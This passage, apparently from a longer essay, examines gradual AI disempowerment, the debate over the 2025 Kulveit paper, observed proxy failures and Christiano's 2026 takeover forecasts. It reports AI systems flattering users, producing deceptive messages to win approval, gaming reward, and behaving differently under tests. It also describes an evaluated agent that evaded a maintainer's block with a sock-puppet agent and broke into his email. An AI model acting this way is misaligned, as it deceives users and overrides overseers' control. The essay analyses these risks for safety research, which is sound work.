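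The answer depends on whose intentions count and on how well the operator understands the result. Part I is mostly about systems that fail their own operators. The 2025 paper adds a distinct case, in which operators get what they asked for and everyone else loses influence. Better intent alignment alone would not prevent this. But if "aligned" only means meeting a specification, many of the systems in Part I would also count as aligned.

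Someone who accepts only Part I can work on prevention mainly through technical alignment research. Kulveit and colleagues also want people to measure how much influence humans still have, limit how much AI systems acquire, and strengthen democratic institutions, which puts them closer to Critch.

### The evidence of influence

The 2025 paper cites Christiano's essay twice, once in its discussion of human oversight of the economy and once under related work. The second citation groups him with Bostrom, Critch and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that many smaller harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. The paper describes Christiano as thinking sudden disempowerment unlikely. That description fits Part II of the essay poorly, because humans lose control quickly there, though not to a single system.

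Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, had commented on the essay in 2019 and offered grounds for "careful optimism". He suggested that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and complex models of the world, in which case proxies might represent them. The 2022 announcement of his research group on complex systems links to *What failure looks like*, as does an essay he published in February 2025, a few days after the paper.

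This shows that Kulveit knew the essay and that the paper acknowledges it as a precursor, but not that the paper grew out of it. The paper's argument about economic competition resembles Critch's stories more closely, and its argument about institutions that no longer need people has no real counterpart in Part I. Readers have drawn the connection more firmly than the paper does. A later forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, describes the paper as "further grounding" for Christiano's prediction.

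### Whether aligned AI would let people stop the slide

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the paper's most controversial point, that we should expect gradual disempowerment even if people align AI with its users and developers, because they will voluntarily hand over more and more power. One commenter replied that this is exactly the sort of problem corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI system helps people notice and correct its mistakes.

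Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, made the fullest case against the paper in August 2025. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that the most convincing versions of its scenario either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in charge. He could see how most people might lose influence once states no longer needed their labour, but found it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose theirs. If alignment worked, these leaders would have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. He guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

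Davidson took more seriously a world in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, which he likened to Christiano's "whimper" scenario. He doubted that it would last, because millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, at more than a hundred times human speed, while disempowerment was under way. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. Systems that sabotaged the work would pose the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He acknowledged that the systems might instead neither help much nor sabotage anything.

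Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thought that gradual disempowerment could still happen if it means that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson answered that even if AI systems met only the weaker standard, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking. Another commenter asked whether the systems in Christiano's two stories really fell far below Kulveit's standard. By Christiano's account they did, since they took actions that they could easily tell their operators didn't want.

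Kulveit also doubted that the people nominally in charge of a state or a large company control it. Britain's tax authority descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he now has almost no say in them. Similarly, AI systems aligned with a government as an institution might leave its leaders to approve whatever the systems proposed. Systems aligned with the president personally would avoid this but would turn a republic into something like a dictatorship.

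A commenter objected that kings had not lost their power so quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. This is a good objection, because it makes the history look more like a series of seizures of power than a slow drift. It doesn't affect Kulveit's other point, that a person can keep a title, and an income in their name, without deciding anything.

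The argument over money was also about what people could fall back on. Davidson expected humans to own the capital, have AI invest it for them and, if AI systems earned wages, tax those wages at more than 50%. Kulveit answered that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than before. Davidson asked why, since they already rely on it completely. One of the paper's co-authors replied that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while someone who lives only on savings or payments may starve if they lose them. Aligned investment advice would not restore the option of working for a living.

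In his original post, Davidson had also tried to make the strongest case for the paper's argument, assuming alignment was solved. People might prefer AI that flatters them, and companies might stop selling truthful systems because the truth about their products made them look bad. The market would reward what customers liked in the short term, even when an unwelcome warning would serve them better. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still considered the risk small. His case resembles Part I in that short-term approval stands in for the customer's real interests, but here developers know how to build a truthful adviser and choose not to.

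One co-author thought elites might understand the danger and accept it anyway. A leader could take a deal that offered a hundred years of wealth and power and then gave everything to an AI system. Each deal would pressure others to make one too, because anyone who refused might fall too far behind to have influence later. The co-author also expected safe AI to be considerably less capable than unsafe AI, so competition could keep people from using a solution they already had. This is similar to the situation of the boards in Critch's scenario, and it is the part of the reply that Davidson's truthful assistants would help with least.

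Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects people to interpret what is happening, form coalitions and fight over it, an upheaval he calls a social singularity. This may happen before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

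On this view, people might stop or redirect the slide even if no one had solved alignment, though the conflict could be very destructive. History partly supports the argument, but many past movements won concessions because employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers, and the 2025 paper is about a world without that need. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the years before automation is complete, when a strike would still cost a government much of its revenue.

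## Proxy failures observed and Christiano's forecast of a fast takeover, 2025 to 2026

People can resist a gradual loss of control only if they notice that something is wrong and have time to act. There is some evidence about whether people notice, because AI systems have already raised measurable scores at people's expense on a small scale.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

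OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy partly to user ratings. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The ratings are a reasonable proxy for good answers, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

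The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These trials relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in them. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

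OpenAI had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when metrics were good. It gave no figure for how far the ratings had diverged from users' interests.

This fits the early part of Christiano's story, in which people find a fault and repair the proxy. OpenAI said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but a user who never learns that the model's advice was bad may stay satisfied.

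### Messages that win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how much deception comes with a given gain in approval. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two messages about each item, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

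The audience's choice was the proxy. The real goal was to win that choice honestly, since El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. They then tested the models on new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or misleading claims. The second version of the training gave these results:

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading or false messages, before and after training |
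|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger by reporting Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8%, as a 188.6% increase. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different versions of the training.

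Popularity and deception often rose together, but not always. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading and won almost no extra customers. Most messages stayed honest. But the models were small and trained for only one round, which is fairly weak optimization.

One pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description never mentioned silicone. El and Zou had the description to check against, but a shopper who saw only the pitch could not have caught this. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain was not limited to simulated shoppers. But El and Zou asked which pitch would make people more likely to buy, not whether they would be happy with the product. Real shoppers can also read reviews, return goods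 and rely on consumer law, which the experiment did not include.

### Users who hand over their judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai. Claude.ai is the chat service of Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and for ones in which users handed over their moral judgments or personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agencies were following them. In others it declared a partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

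An AI model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, but this standard is loose because it counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

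Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. The true rates are probably higher, because people may never realize that something went wrong, or may not return to the chat to say so.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted, but above average when users had come to believe something false. The thumbs-up is a useful proxy for users' interests only when they recognize the harm. Of the three cases, this one most closely matches Part I, although nobody knows how the same users would have rated a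 better answer.

Instead of training only on raw ratings, developers often use a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite bad answers, letting it choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Its choices didn't change the rate of bad answers much. Anthropic's training signal was therefore less harmful than the ratings alone would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem. Few users questioned the false claims or pushed back.

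Two of the study's authors also worked on the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study suggests how the two problems could connect. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone well before AI replaces either group. If those who use AI also adopt its judgments, important work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs. The study offers this as a possibility and has no data on it.

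In each of the three cases, someone found the gap by looking at something other than the score, such as expert testers' impressions, a product description or the conversation itself, so none of them shows a society losing the ability to steer. Part I depends on such checks eventually failing across a whole society, which would probably take much longer than it takes for a single product to fail.

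### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

Christiano now thinks there may be little time. In November 2026 he gave the three public Hinton Lectures in Toronto and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen.

Christiano opened the first lecture by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today. Even the American president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it. He thought a takeover would end human self-determination even if they survived.

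This definition describes an end state but not how fast it arrives, so it could also include a slow loss of control. However, the dates he gave allow little time for that.

| Forecast | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within three years | "Something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible |
| Takeover within one year | About 10% | None stated |
| Takeover within one year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |
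| Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Development stays on its current path and doesn't slow |

Christiano gave the 10% as a rough figure, telling Patel that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He hoped that the three-year risk was below 50% because governments might slow development, but still thought it would be exceptionally high. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, the last two rows imply that he put the chance of takeover, given superintelligence, at well over 30%. That fits his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

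Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own research. Better AI would do more and better research, which would produce even better AI. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano described AI going from relatively moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that such a transition would look smooth.

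According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano cited as evidence of rapid progress hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Mathematics suits AI training because a computer can often check the answer. Developers can also quickly measure the results of much AI research, so success in mathematics is some reason to expect rapid progress in AI research too. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as governing well, which nobody can score quickly.

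A transition of a few months would be faster than Christiano suggested in 2019, when he put a robot takeover a year or so after people lost the ability to steer. OpenAI withdrew a bad update within days, but a legislature can take years to change a law. In a few months, people might repair some individual products but not the institutions that had come to rely on them.

Christiano now emphasizes rapid takeover, but he hasn't necessarily abandoned Part I, since the 2019 essay already allowed for a fast takeoff. Parts of the older story also appear in the new one. In one lecture he said that AI could play groups of people off against one another, and that a person on the street might not know whether to blame AI, a government or a technology company. Similarly, people in Part I disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

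Competitive pressure also remains. Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until they have better safeguards, and to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Otherwise, if one country decided further development was unsafe, a rival with stolen technology could carry on. He told Patel that better security would take months at least, possibly six to 12. He also acknowledged that few people share his view.

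### The measurement problem inside the lab

The fast scenario also starts with a bad proxy. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's concern that training rewards AI for getting a high score and not for really helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. In a September 2026 statement, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, teaches models to get as much reward as possible. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, he said this could lead AI systems to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had shown that the danger was more than theoretical.

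In the Toronto lectures, he gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

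The flattering version of GPT-4o gained approval by telling people what they wanted to hear. The Claude agent worked against a person who could have stopped it, which is much closer to the influence-seeking of Part II. Christiano expected this kind of behaviour to make bad proxies permanent. The incident doesn't show that Claude wanted power for its own sake, but a system may take control just because doing so helps it finish a task.

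Safety tests have a similar weakness. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A good result may show only that the system behaves well when it expects a test. Developers who used such results to decide whether to continue would be relying on another proxy, with far more at stake than a chatbot's popularity.

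### Reasons to expect slower change

Other researchers also expect superintelligence soon, though not necessarily within a year. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed that he expected it in roughly two to three years. That would give people more time to respond than a one-year timeline, but probably not enough for the long, gradual loss of control that many readers thought the 2019 essay described.

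Stephen Casper, a professor who wants taxes and regulation to restrain the leading AI companies, disagrees more fundamentally. In an interview with Liron Shapira, he was relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence driving humans extinct. He was more concerned that a handful of companies would hold extremely powerful AI and enfeeble the public. His main scenario is a form of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

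A central disagreement was over Casper's suggestion that the ceiling on intelligence might not be very high. If he is right, automated research would soon run into diminishing returns, and AI might never become capable enough to overpower people quickly. But a low ceiling would do little to prevent Part I, because the 100 billion AI "employees" Christiano once imagined wouldn't need to be smarter than a good human expert.

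Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, had found that AI progress had doubled. The slowdown suggests that businesses are adopting AI more slowly than its abilities are improving. This is a reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy within a year, but it is weaker evidence against Christiano's forecast, because a company can automate its own research without selling anything. If AI spread slowly while research sped up, the public might see fewer of the small failures that could warn them in time.
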